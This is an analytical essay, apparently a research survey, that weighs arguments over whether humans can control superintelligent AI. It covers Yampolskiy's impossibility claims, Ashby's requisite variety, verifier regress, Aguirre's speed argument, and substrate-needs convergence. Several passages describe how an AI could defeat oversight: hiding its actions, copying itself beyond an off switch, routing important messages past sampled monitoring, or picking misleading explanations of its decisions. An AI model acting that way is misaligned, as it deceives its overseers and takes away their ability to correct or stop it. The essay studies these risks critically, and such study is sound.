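Brcic and Yampolskiy concede much of this. They write that the proof covers only explicit control, and that it applies equally to humans who receive orders and even to a person's control over themselves. They find this counter-intuitive and call for more research on the other three kinds of control. Armies still function even though an officer can shout "Disobey!" at a soldier. Under Brcic and Yampolskiy's own definition, which doesn't mention orders, A controls B if A can influence B so as to bring about the states of the world that A wants. So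 if someone shouts "Disobey!" without wanting the car to do anything in particular, they lose no control in this sense when it drives on.

### Must people choose between control and safety?

Yampolskiy's case against delegated control starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy argues that an AI serving this idealized humanity would either force unfamiliar values on present people or replace them with people who hold those values.

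This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's proposal, but the general argument Yampolskiy builds on it is weaker. He writes that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because one with the same values would not be very useful. But a doctor who shares a patient's goal of getting healthy is still useful, because the doctor knows more about how to achieve it.

Yampolskiy offers no separate proof for implicit and aligned control. Karl von Wendt and Remmelt Ellen summarized his paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and a commenter objected that discussing two extremes doesn't show that nothing between them can work. The self-driving car example supports this objection, because a car that pulls over onto the shoulder does what the passenger asked, and does it more safely than a car that stops on the spot.

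Yampolskiy also claims that increased autonomy is "synonymous with decreased safety". Anti-lock brakes are a counterexample, because they take a decision away from the driver to prevent a skid. He could reply that this works only as long as the machine makes good decisions and people can overrule it, and that neither may be true of a superintelligence. That is a serious worry about how the trade-off changes as AI becomes more capable. He draws the trade-off as two curves, with control falling and autonomy rising, but he doesn't derive them from a model or data. He also allows for a point of equilibrium where a system "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

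Malicious users are a harder problem for anyone who wants both control and safety. An AI that obeys them is unsafe, and Yampolskiy argues that protecting it against them takes control away from everyone else too. He is right that a machine can't obey everyone without causing harm if some people want to do harm. But a bank's computer rejects a thief's commands and remains under the bank's control. People can decide who may give which orders, although for a superintelligence this decision would give somebody enormous power.

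### Prediction and explanation

Yampolskiy gives a short proof that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof assumes that people can predict a system's decisions only by thinking as well as it does. But someone with a copy of the program could run it and read off its decisions without being clever. The conclusion is plausible for unaided people, but it is about predicting every decision exactly. An amateur playing chess against the strongest program cannot predict its moves, but can predict that all of them will be legal. Safety depends on predicting limits like this on what a system will do. The filter of Melo and colleagues,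 for instance, guarantees such a limit.

The amateur can also predict that the program will win. This is a reason for concern, because if a superintelligence pursued a goal that conflicted with ours, we might expect to lose without being able to see how. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that the proof does not rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough, and ask how much predictability people need.

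Yampolskiy similarly claims that some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible to humans. One of his arguments is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some other minds have more, so humans can never fully understand those minds. This is true if understanding a system takes a separate mental state for each of the system's states. But in that sense nobody can understand a simple counter with enough digits, even though one short rule explains everything it does. A superintelligence may have no such short explanation, but we can't show this by counting its states.

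One result in the survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy is more useful in practice. If an explanation is simpler than the process behind a decision, several explanations may fit the decision equally well. Someone who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether it is the true one, so a dishonest system can choose whichever makes it look good. For example, a system that rejected a loan because of the applicant's religion could cite the applicant's income. The better the system can predict what the examiner will believe, the more it can mislead them without being caught. Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch a proof, but the argument is a good reason not to rely on a system's account of itself. In the loan example, the bank could still find the bias by changing the stated religion on applications and comparing the decisions.

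### Who verifies the verifier?

If people use a verifier to check an AI, the verifier may be wrong, so they need to check the verifier, then whatever checks it, and so on. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Yampolskiy described this regress informally in 2017. In his 2022 article, Yampolskiy makes the same kind of argument about control. He says whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is, so people would need a well-controlled "super-superintelligence" before they could design a controlled superintelligence.

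Yampolskiy discusses one apparent counterexample, which is that babies get their far more intelligent parents to look after them. He replies that babies may be safe, but they aren't in control. This reply is good but limited, since babies don't design their parents the way people design AI systems.

Checking something is often much easier than producing it, so a verifier can be far less capable than whoever supplies the proof. For example, the program that checked the long proof about the Busy Beaver candidate Skelet #17 could never have found that proof itself.

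Gumbau Mezquita tries to turn the regress into a theorem. He considers a tower of systems $M_0, M_1, M_2, \ldots$ in which $M_0$ is the AGI that people want to control and each $M_{n+1}$ supervises $M_n$. Every supervisor is Turing-complete and modifies itself in a way that meets the conditions of his theorem about self-modification, so no general method can determine whether a supervisor will keep working correctly. Adding another supervisor only moves the problem up a level. A finite tower always has an unsupervised system at the top, and in an infinite tower the problem is undecidable at every level.

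This argument is against scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise highly capable AI systems with weaker or comparable ones, for instance by having two systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Gumbau Mezquita thinks all such methods face a dilemma, because a supervisor weaker than the system observes only part of its behaviour and can miss harmful changes, while one strong enough to observe everything is itself an AGI and needs supervision.

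The theorem has the same gap as the one about self-modification, since developers need an answer only for the supervisor they use. They can also choose one that never modifies itself, and the theorem then doesn't apply, even if the supervisor is Turing-complete. The other half of the dilemma fails for a reason that came up with Agarwal's second theorem. Gumbau Mezquita's proof that a weak supervisor can miss harmful changes applies only to supervisors that look at a system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. A supervisor that reads the code, or a proof about it, can cover all inputs at once.

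A small, fixed proof checker, like the one that could approve a system's successors, has both advantages, since it never changes and it works on proofs. It could also check proofs about single actions. If it is short enough for people to read in full, they don't need a more intelligent system to supervise it. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that such a checker can be fast, but he points out that the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This limit makes the AI less useful, but it doesn't restart the regress.

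So the regress can stop, but without certainty, because people still have to trust the axioms, the rules and the computer that runs the checker, and make sure that the AI in use is the one the proof describes. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned readers about bugs in a program because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

Errors in the checker are easier to deal with than mistakes in the specification. Suppose two teams write checkers independently, and each checker accepts one faulty proof in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, only one faulty proof in a million will pass both. But a second checker gives no protection against a mistake in the specification, because both would be checking the same wrong statement.

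Most of the difficulty lies in the specification. A proof can show that a program never sends a certain command, but people want to know that nobody will get hurt, which also depends on the world outside the program. Yampolskiy quotes Jilk, who points out that nobody has a complete physical model linking an agent's actions to their results. He also quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that a proof based on today's physics may lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

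Yampolskiy is right that verification cannot give absolute certainty. But he says the same of mathematical proofs, which he argues also give people only probabilistic confidence. By this standard even Pythagoras' theorem is not fully verified, so the standard is too strict to help much in deciding which machines are too dangerous to build.

### Five kinds of impossibility

Much of Yampolskiy's article collects results from other fields, including control theory, economics and the search for messages from extraterrestrials. Linda Linsefors, who gave feedback on the summary by von Wendt and Ellen, thought this collection was among the most important parts of the paper and that the summary undersold it. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort such results into five categories. The last column of this table adds what each example leaves possible.

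| Category | Example | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rice's theorem | One algorithm that sorts all programs by what they compute | Proofs about particular programs |
| Indistinguishability | Limits on inferring preferences | Learning what people want from their behaviour alone | Inference that also uses assumptions about people |
| Induction | "No free lunch" theorems | A learning method that is better than others across all possible problems | Methods that work well on the problems people have |
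| Trade-offs | Fairness theorems | Several kinds of fairness at once, in most cases | Choosing which kind matters most |
| Intractability | Calculating the ethical effects of actions | Going through every possible consequence | Approximations and rules of thumb |

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or may have wanted to lose and played well, and the moves are the same either way. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that even a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem in general. People sensibly assume that most players want to win, but an AI would have to get that assumption from somewhere other than the moves.

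The "no free lunch" theorems average a method's performance over every possible world, giving each world equal weight. Suppose a program has to predict the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. For every world in which the next digit is 1, there is another with the same past in which it is 0, so every method of prediction is right half the time on average. Learning works in practice because the real world has patterns, and a method that suits those patterns does better than chance.

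To illustrate the fairness result, suppose a bank uses a test that flags 80% of the people who will fail to repay a loan and 20% of those who will repay it, and that these rates are the same for two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, half will fail to repay. The test flags 40 people who won't repay and 10 who will, so 80% of the flags are correct. In group B, only a fifth will fail to repay. The test flags 16 people who won't repay and 16 who will, so only 50% of the flags are correct. The error rates are equal, but a flag is less reliable in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova and, independently, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that such conflicts are unavoidable unless the test is perfect or both groups fail to repay at the same rate.

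Intractability arises because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If $N$ agents each choose among $M$ actions at each of $L$ steps, there are $M^{NL}$ possible courses of events. With ten agents, ten actions and ten steps, that makes $10^{100}$. An AI could never evaluate all of them, but neither could a person, and people still make reasonable decisions.

Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some of the theorems are too specific or contain implicit assumptions that limit their application. Some of Yampolskiy's own arguments have this problem. He argues, for example, that Rice's theorem must apply to safety because safety is "the most non-trivial property possible". But in the theorem's sense, a property is either trivial or non-trivial, and there are no degrees.

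Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude from the deductive results that a 100% guarantee of safety is impossible, but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. One of their reasons, the limits of deductive systems, is insufficient because those limits still allow proofs about particular programs. Their stronger reason is that machines exist in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows, so a proof about a program can't give certainty about what will happen in reality. This is true of every machine, including a lift. They ask, but don't answer, how high a probability of safety would be enough.

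### Do the limits add up?

Yampolskiy argues that solving the control problem requires solving several sub-problems that are known to be unsolvable. This form of argument is valid, because if control requires $X$ and $X$ is impossible, then control is impossible. He accepts that "just one argument would suffice", but says he offers many because the question is so important. If researchers overcome some of the obstacles, others will remain.

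Citing many impossibility theorems would be a good answer to someone who doubted one or two of the proofs, but the main weakness in Yampolskiy's case is the claim that control requires ideals such as full prediction, full explanation and full verification. People control many things without reaching any of these. An employer can't predict everything an employee will do, and a pilot can't explain every detail of an aircraft's software. Adequate control of a superintelligence may require far more than adequate control of an aircraft, but somebody has to show that it requires one of the things the theorems rule out. More theorems about other ideals wouldn't show this.

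Yampolskiy can also reply that only perfect control is adequate when a single failure could be irreversible. That would connect the theorems to his conclusion, but it is a judgement about acceptable risk, not a theorem. He relies on two further premises, that control would have to last indefinitely and that the burden of proof lies with those who think control is possible.

The impossibility results could still make adequate control less likely without proving it impossible. Rice's theorem is true whether or not people can control a superintelligence, so its truth alone isn't evidence either way. It becomes evidence against control when it rules out an approach that people were counting on. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five independent approaches to control and each has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. If theorems ruled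 out two of them, the chance would fall to $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. This example may overstate the theorems' effect, because most of them rule out only a perfect version of an approach.

Counting each result as separate evidence is also misleading. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the vast majority of their deductive results rest on the same mathematical construction, which combines the liar paradox with Cantor's diagonal argument. Gumbau Mezquita likewise describes his theorems about fixed systems, self-modification and supervision as one recurring obstruction. Anyone who has already taken the halting problem into account should not lower their estimate of the chance that advanced AI can be controlled again for each of its consequences.

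The argument from many separate weaknesses is stronger when it is about ordinary failures. If a system is safe only when all of its 100 parts work, and each part has a 99% chance of working, the chance that the whole system works is only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. But if safeguards overlap, three that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss only 0.1%, as long as they fail independently.

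Yampolskiy has the first of these situations in mind when he writes that defenders have to secure everything while attackers need only one way in. A superintelligence looking for weaknesses might also find one plan that defeats all three safeguards, so that they no longer fail independently. This is a good reason to expect control to become harder as systems become more capable. But this argument depends on how the safeguards are built and how the system behaves, and the impossibility theorems add very little to it.

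Yampolskiy also answers the objection that developers can choose a design they can check. He agrees in theory, but doubts that they will. About 10,000 people attend a leading machine learning conference, he says, and perhaps 100 go to its safety workshop. He infers about a 1% chance that safety-minded researchers will build an early AGI. If they are ten times as productive as everyone else, the chance rises to about 9%. That leaves a 91% chance that people will have to deal with what he calls an arbitrary AI.

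The estimate is very rough, since attendance at a workshop is weak evidence of who will build AGI or how carefully. It also doesn't make Rice's theorem relevant again, since the "arbitrary" AI would still be one particular program. Yet the argument may be the most important in the article. One company's controllable design doesn't help much if another company builds a more dangerous one first. The obstacle here is competition between developers, which, unlike a theorem, can be changed by laws and agreements.

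Yampolskiy concludes that a safe design for superintelligence does not exist, but also that "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". These statements are compatible only if the first "safe" means perfectly safe. He suggests that developers explore collections of powerful but narrow systems, which would be easier to control individually and might together do the work of an AGI. He also wants people to keep the option of undoing any decision to put AI in charge. His proofs don't establish which intelligent systems humans can control and which they cannot, and he asks future researchers to find out.

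## Must a controller be as complex as the machine it controls?

Yampolskiy's claim that a controller must be at least as intelligent as what it controls resembles an older idea from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved that a controller with few available responses has a limited ability to counter many different disturbances. In 1970 he and Conant published a theorem under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Some people now cite these results as evidence that humans cannot control a machine more complex than themselves.

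### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's law is about a simple game. A disturbance occurs, the controller sees it and picks a response, and the two together determine the outcome. Here is a version with eight disturbances and two responses, X and Y:

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome after X | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Outcome after Y | b | a | d | c | f | e | h | g |

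A controller that always picks X gets eight different outcomes. One that picks X for odd-numbered disturbances and Y for even-numbered ones gets only a, c, e and g. No strategy can get fewer than four, because no outcome appears twice in the same row. Each response can therefore produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, and the two responses together can produce it for at most two. Eight disturbances must lead to at least $8/2 = 4$ outcomes.

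With $D$ disturbances and $R$ responses, there are at least $D/R$ outcomes. Ashby preferred logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

$$V_O \geq V_D - V_R$$

Here $V_O$, $V_D$ and $V_R$ are the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, where variety is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. In the example, this gives $3 - 1 = 2$ bits, which corresponds to four outcomes. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety".

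The law assumes that no outcome repeats within a row. If the same response can lead to the same outcome for up to $k$ disturbances, the minimum falls to $D/(kR)$. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopedia entry, calls this reduction "buffering". A tortoise's shell, for example, turns many bites and blows into the same harmless outcome while the tortoise does nothing.

The law also counts outcomes whether or not they are good. If a, c, e and g are all acceptable, the controller with two responses succeeds every time. More generally, if $A$ outcomes are acceptable, a controller that always succeeds needs at least $D/(kA)$ responses. It needs many responses only if there are many disturbances, few of them cancel out by themselves, and few outcomes are acceptable.

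Variety is also different from complexity or intelligence. A dial with a thousand positions has more variety than a chess grandmaster who can only press one of two buttons. Ashby warned against blaming a system's size for the difficulty of regulating it, because the difficulty usually depends on the variety of the disturbances.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem is about a system whose state $s$ varies with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds to each state with an action $r$, which it may choose at random, and $s$ and $r$ together determine the outcome. The best regulators make the outcomes as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure predictability by entropy, which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more spread out. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state with the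 same action, so that $r = h(s)$ for some function $h$.

The proof is short. Suppose in some state a best regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting a little probability towards whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator wasn't the best. All the actions it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one of them and drop the others.

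The theorem shows that a good regulator doesn't need to act at random. The regulator counts as a "model" only because its action is a function of the system's state, and a function may ignore some or all of its input. If doing nothing gives the same outcome in every state, then a brick is the simplest best regulator and, by this definition, a model of the system.

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally good regulators aren't models, though these are needlessly complex. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, goes further in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. He considers the claim in Conant and Ashby's title "simply false" if "making a model" has its usual meaning, such as reconstructing a system's variables from information about them. Their proof shows that the regulator behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then chose an action, but not that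 anything inside the regulator does this. Wentworth offers a modified theorem with a condition under which a regulator must build a model.

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the 1970 theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its restricted setting. They prove a different version, in which an outside observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model, though that doesn't make the regulator complex.

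None of this gives a minimum size for a controller, because the function $h$ can map a billion states to two actions. The theorem is also a poor fit for safety. It measures a regulator's success by how low the entropy of the outcomes is, so a regulator that brings about the same disaster every time counts as perfect. The theorem also assumes that the system's probabilities stay constant, or at least change slowly. An AI that learns, or that reacts to how people control it, would break this assumption. Conant and Ashby say that a regulator would then need a mapping that changes along with the system.

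"The Verification Gap", an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, nevertheless cites the theorem alongside those of Rice and Gödel to argue that absolute control of general-purpose AI is impossible. It also claims that effective safety checks must be as complex as the systems they oversee. That claim doesn't follow from any of the three theorems, and the small proof checker that could approve an AI's successors is a counterexample. The essay also recommends building AI from parts that people can formally verify, which would be of little use if every check had to be as complex as the thing it checks. It calls for several layers of defence, a budget for the risks that remain, and stronger international institutions, rather than a ban.

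### What makes a thermostat work

A simple thermostat has two responses, on and off, and a small room contains about $10^{27}$ molecules of air. The thermostat can still control the room's temperature because it doesn't have to control each molecule. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* treats the thermostat as the standard example of a regulator.

A thermostat succeeds partly because its target is coarse. An enormous number of arrangements of the air molecules in a room have the same temperature, and a range of temperatures is acceptable. The temperature in ten minutes also depends on the present temperature, the weather and the heater, and hardly at all on where each molecule is, so the thermostat can ignore those details.

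Not every coarse description has this second property. If we know whether each of two whole numbers is even, we can tell whether their product is even. But we can't tell the first digit of the product from the first digits of the two numbers. For instance, 10 and 15 both begin with 1, but $10 \times 10 = 100$ begins with 1 while $15 \times 15 = 225$ begins with 2.

Researchers in a field called Limits to Control count AI as safe if the conditions that its operation causes stay within the range humans need to survive. This target is coarse, because a great many possible futures meet it, including many that people would hate. By Ashby's law, a controller can therefore be less complex than it would have to be for a narrower target. So an argument that humans can't control every detail of what a superintelligence does doesn't show that they can't survive it.

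But survival is more like the first digit than like evenness. We can't predict whether everyone will be alive next year just from knowing that everyone is alive today, because the answer may depend on a detail such as whether somebody has altered a few genes in a virus. Survival also depends on food, air, climate and disease at once, and no single control affects it the way a heater affects temperature.

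Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulators that react to errors from regulators that react to the causes of errors. When a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the body produce more heat. Nerves in the cow's skin detect cold air and trigger a response before the blood cools. A thermostat that measures room temperature reacts to errors, and it works because a slightly cold room does no lasting damage. Because nobody can wait for human extinction to begin and then correct it, people would have to act on its causes or early signs, and they would need to know which ones matter.

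Engineers usually guarantee a coarse target by controlling something narrower. A nuclear operator keeps the reactor's temperature and pressure within limits rather than trying to predict the health of everyone nearby. For an AI, such limits might apply to its computing power, running time or access to laboratories, all of which are easier to measure than survival. As with conservative containment, it is an open question whether limits that guarantee survival also leave a system useful.

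Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a preprint, make the choice of target central. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and they observe that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. In their account, being in control takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
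- requisite variety, which includes physical power and how often one can intervene;
- enough agreement between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole.

On this view, control comes in levels, and losing it at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. A city that cannot direct the software scheduling its food deliveries may still be able to make sure that everyone eats, perhaps by keeping a second supplier. The reverse can also happen. Chin and colleagues argue that AI systems far below superintelligence can already disrupt things people care about, without any AI gaining control. So requisite variety is one of several conditions for control, and a controller that meets it can still fail by lacking one of the others.

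### Facing an opponent

Many people who worry about superintelligence expect it to resist control, unlike a room regulated by a thermostat. In the game as Ashby set it up, the opponent's intelligence doesn't change the calculation. If the table contains an acceptable response to every disturbance, and the controller sees the disturbance and moves last, the controller wins even if a genius picks the disturbances.

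An off switch shows how much this can achieve. If it works, pressing it stops the machine, whatever the machine was about to do. The row for "off" in the table would have the same letter in every column, so Ashby's law would impose no minimum on the number of responses, and a person with one button could stop a machine of any complexity.

An intelligent opponent is dangerous because it can undermine the conditions an off button needs to work. It can hide what it is doing, so that nobody knows when to press the button. It can copy itself to another computer, so that pressing the button no longer has the same effect every time. Or it can do irreversible damage before anyone reacts. These serious dangers have little to do with whether the controller is as complex as the machine.

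A regulator can't use more information than it receives. Ashby illustrates this with an exercise about a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its movements by a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits per letter. Together they can report 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the enemy's ten million. The general could still defend himself if most of the movements made no difference, but an enemy who knew what the signallers reported would put the important movements into the other 94%. A developer who reads a sample of an AI's messages is in a similar position, and is safe only if the AI cannot tell or influence which messages people read.

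Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, makes speed part of the argument. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) says that meaningful human control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that this level of control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable, and writes in the subtitle that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

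Aguirre compares humanity with a chief executive who runs at one fiftieth of the company's speed. During the executive's eight-hour day, the company would do 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. While the executive spent ten minutes on a decision, the company would do more than eight hours of work. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wrote that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. At 500 times human speed, the company would do two working weeks of work in the same ten minutes.

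The comparison vividly shows how little a slow supervisor would see, but one decision per working day isn't obviously too few. Shareholders vote about once a year and still have some control over companies, because most employees cooperate, auditors and courts work at the same speed as the company, and a company can rarely ruin itself in a day. The executive would lose control if these protections also failed.

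The executive could also require a signature for every large payment. The company would then have to wait, so its speed would no longer help it get around the executive. But it would lose much of the benefit of being fast, and a rival without the rule would overtake it. Aguirre's comparison is therefore better evidence that people will be tempted to give up control than that they cannot keep it. It also doesn't show how the executive would enforce the rule against employees determined to break it.

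Aguirre's main argument is that control is adversarial, with humans facing an entity that is faster, more strategic and more capable. This is persuasive if the system's goals conflict with ours, but that is an assumption about how AI systems will turn out. Another of his arguments is meant to apply even to a perfectly aligned system. People might be unable to direct such a system and still get what they wanted, so the loss would be of a different kind. They might, for example, be unable to change their minds later, which Chin and colleagues would count as a loss of control. The five requirements are demanding in any case. People might be able to shut down a superintelligence without understanding it at all, so a proof that all five can't be met together would leave open whether people could be safe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that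 the essay "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety", which seems fair, since its argument isn't a theorem.

Ashby also described how a small controller can manage a much larger system. Twenty men who tried to adjust the temperature and humidity of two thousand rooms by hand might well fail, but they may succeed if they instead maintain air conditioners, because each machine gets its information directly from its own room. Under the law, a controller cannot amplify its own capacity, but it can draw on capacity from elsewhere. This answers the claim that only a "super-superintelligence" could control a superintelligence, since people could rely on many simpler machines. If those machines are themselves capable AI systems, however, they might deceive the people who maintain them, which an air conditioner would not do, so people would need some reason to trust them.

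### The hashiness model

The thermostat works because the details of the room mostly cancel out. Anders Sandberg, who studied question-answering AI in the confinement debate, has proposed a way to study systems whose details don't cancel out. The idea grew out of conversations with Forrest Landry, who argues that nobody can contain AGI. They call it the "hashiness" model, after hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that changing one bit changes about half of the output.

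The model represents the AGI as a function from strings of bits to strings of bits. A researcher can vary the function's circuit complexity, which is the number of elementary operations needed to compute it, and its hashiness, which is how strongly it mixes its inputs. The question is whether a predicate, a test that answers yes or no, can keep the function's outputs acceptable, and how complex the predicate has to be.

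Two functions show why mixing matters. Both take 100 bits and return one, and an output of 1 counts as harmful. The first function copies the first bit of its input, so a test that reads only that bit predicts every harmful output. The second returns 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd. If the input is random, a test that reads 99 of the 100 bits does no better than chance, because flipping the unread bit always flips the output. A test that reads all 100 bits can predict the output perfectly. The second function is still easy to compute, so a system can be strongly mixing without being complex.

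For a good cryptographic hash function, there is no known way to predict the output faster than computing it, even with the whole input. Anyone who hoped to forecast the behaviour of such a machine with a simpler device would therefore fail. But Melo and colleagues' filter doesn't need a forecast, because it waits for the output and replaces it if it is harmful. Testing one bit of a hash function's output, for example, is trivial, however thoroughly the function mixes its inputs.

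The filter works only if harm is visible in the output, but Landry's circle is concerned with harm that appears later, in the world. Their model therefore includes a loop in which the AGI's outputs change the environment and the environment provides the AGI's next inputs. Repeating this loop can make even weak mixing strong. If each round doubles a small difference, one part in a billion grows to the size of the whole in 30 rounds, and a controller that has to approve the entire future in advance would fail.

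A controller that can intervene in every round can do much better. Someone riding a bicycle can't calculate in advance every movement that will keep it upright for an hour, but can correct each wobble as it comes. In the doubling example, the controller's uncertainty doubles each round, and a single yes-or-no measurement can halve it again. One bit of new information per round is then enough to keep track of the system, as long as the controller can also correct what it sees. Control therefore depends on how fast errors grow compared with how fast somebody can notice and correct them, so Aguirre's worry about speed applies here too.

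A coarse target can also remain predictable when the details are strongly mixed. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day six months ahead, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. A theorem about hashiness would have to show that human survival is as sensitive to the details of an AI's behaviour as a single day's weather is to the details of the atmosphere. It would also have to allow for the fact that a useful AI can't be a hash function throughout, because people want similar answers to similar questions. An AI could still behave regularly in ordinary use while its long-term effects depended on tiny details, and a proof should probably address this case.

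No such proof exists yet. In late 2024 Remmelt Ellen, who co-wrote the LessWrong summary of Yampolskiy's paper, invited volunteers to help put the argument into mathematics through AI Safety Camp, a programme for research teams. The announcement acknowledged that nobody had constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proves uncontainability from empirically sound premises. It said that Landry had formalized his reasoning, but in a mixture of computer programs and analytical language that other researchers could not readily use, and that explaining the model to Sandberg had taken eight hours of conversation. Ellen asked readers to hold back criticism until they understood the argument, but admitted that he couldn't give them good evidence beforehand that the effort would be worthwhile.

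The team hoped to have at least one paper drafted by the following April. A paper on the model by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron was also promised, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by October 2026. Until it does, hashiness is a research proposal with a clear question and no published result. Even a successful proof would cover only the first half of Landry's case, that a control system inside an AGI could not correct all of the AGI's effects. His claim that those effects would eventually kill all humans needs a separate argument about selection among machines.

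## Would selection among machines defeat human control in the long run?

Landry's argument about selection is called "substrate-needs convergence". A substrate is the material something is made of, and Landry argues that self-sustaining machines would gradually change the Earth to suit their own material, whatever their designers intended. Ellen, whom Landry mentors, has spent years explaining the argument to other researchers. In *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of LessWrong posts, Will Petillo (2024) presents it as the claim that nobody can, even in principle, build such machines that are compatible with biological life.

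The argument is about self-sufficient machines that run their own mines, chemical plants and chip factories and learn as they operate. It doesn't apply to a chatbot or to any system that needs people to replace its broken parts.

### From spare parts to extinction

Machine parts wear out, so self-sufficient machinery has to keep making new ones, and it also keeps learning new code. The new parts and code differ from the old, and some of the differences affect how often the machinery keeps or copies them. If the software in one factory happens to order slightly more of the chips it runs on, more chips will run that software, even though nobody intended this. Over many rounds, the parts that bring about the conditions they need become more common. For example, machines might last longer in dry air with little oxygen because they would rust less, but humans would suffocate.

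*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Petillo, 2024) divides the argument into nine steps. The table's right-hand column adds what kind of claim each one is.

| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No system can fully sense, model and act on its surroundings | Partly logical, but how much it misses is empirical |
| 2 | Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects it can't foresee | Empirical |
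| 3 | Some of its new parts will tend to grow more than it intended | Empirical |
| 4 | Selection favours those parts | Logical, if they pass on their traits and nothing suppresses them |
| 5 | Preserving the original goals takes more control than any system can have | Presented as logical, but unproven |
| 6 | The whole system becomes more and more directed at growth | Follows from steps 3 to 5 |
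| 7 | Machines and living things need incompatible conditions | Empirical |
| 8 | Machines have an advantage over living things | Empirical |
| 9 | Machines eventually destroy all biological life | Follows if the other steps hold everywhere for long enough |

Petillo claims only that the argument is plausible. Ellen and several critics agree that step 5 matters most. Steps 1 to 4 could all be true of a machine that notices and corrects its mistakes.

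### Needs instead of goals

Many arguments about dangerous AI begin with the AI's goals. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, for example, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and stay in operation. *The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts this with substrate-needs convergence, which results from selection acting on a system from outside and doesn't require the system to plan. Small dinosaurs didn't evolve feathers in order to fly, and machines could likewise come to poison the air without aiming to.

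Defenders often mention *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats. Infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so cats eat them more often. The parasite has no goals, and the rat is far more intelligent, but the rat's behaviour helps the parasite reproduce. By analogy, a superintelligence that starts out caring about humans might still end up with parts that push it in another direction.

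The argument therefore depends on what the machines are made of. A commenter on Petillo's post asked whether it would apply to bioengineered creatures that did the work of advanced AI. The reply was that it wouldn't, or only to a limited extent, because such creatures would need roughly the same environment as humans.

However, the argument overlooks how an AI that starts out caring about humans might respond to it. One commenter pointed out that a superintelligence could work out the argument for itself. If the argument is sound and the AI wants what humans want, it will shut itself down or refuse to become self-sufficient. One reply was that this might come too late, because when a system that has spread around the world tries to shut itself down, the parts that are hardest to shut down survive. This is a good reply, but it only applies to an AI that discovers the problem after it has spread.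 Petillo adds that if one AI holds itself back, somebody else will build one that doesn't. That may also be true, but it is Yampolskiy's point about competition between developers rather than a limit on control.

### How much control is enough?

Ellen defends step 5 by comparing the effects that a control system can correct with those that selection can act on. A control system has a limited number of sensors and limited computing power, so it can correct only a small part of what the machinery does to the world. Selection acts on every physical effect that helps a part to persist, including effects that no sensor measures. Ellen calls this difference a "fundamental inequality" and concludes that evolution must overcome control.

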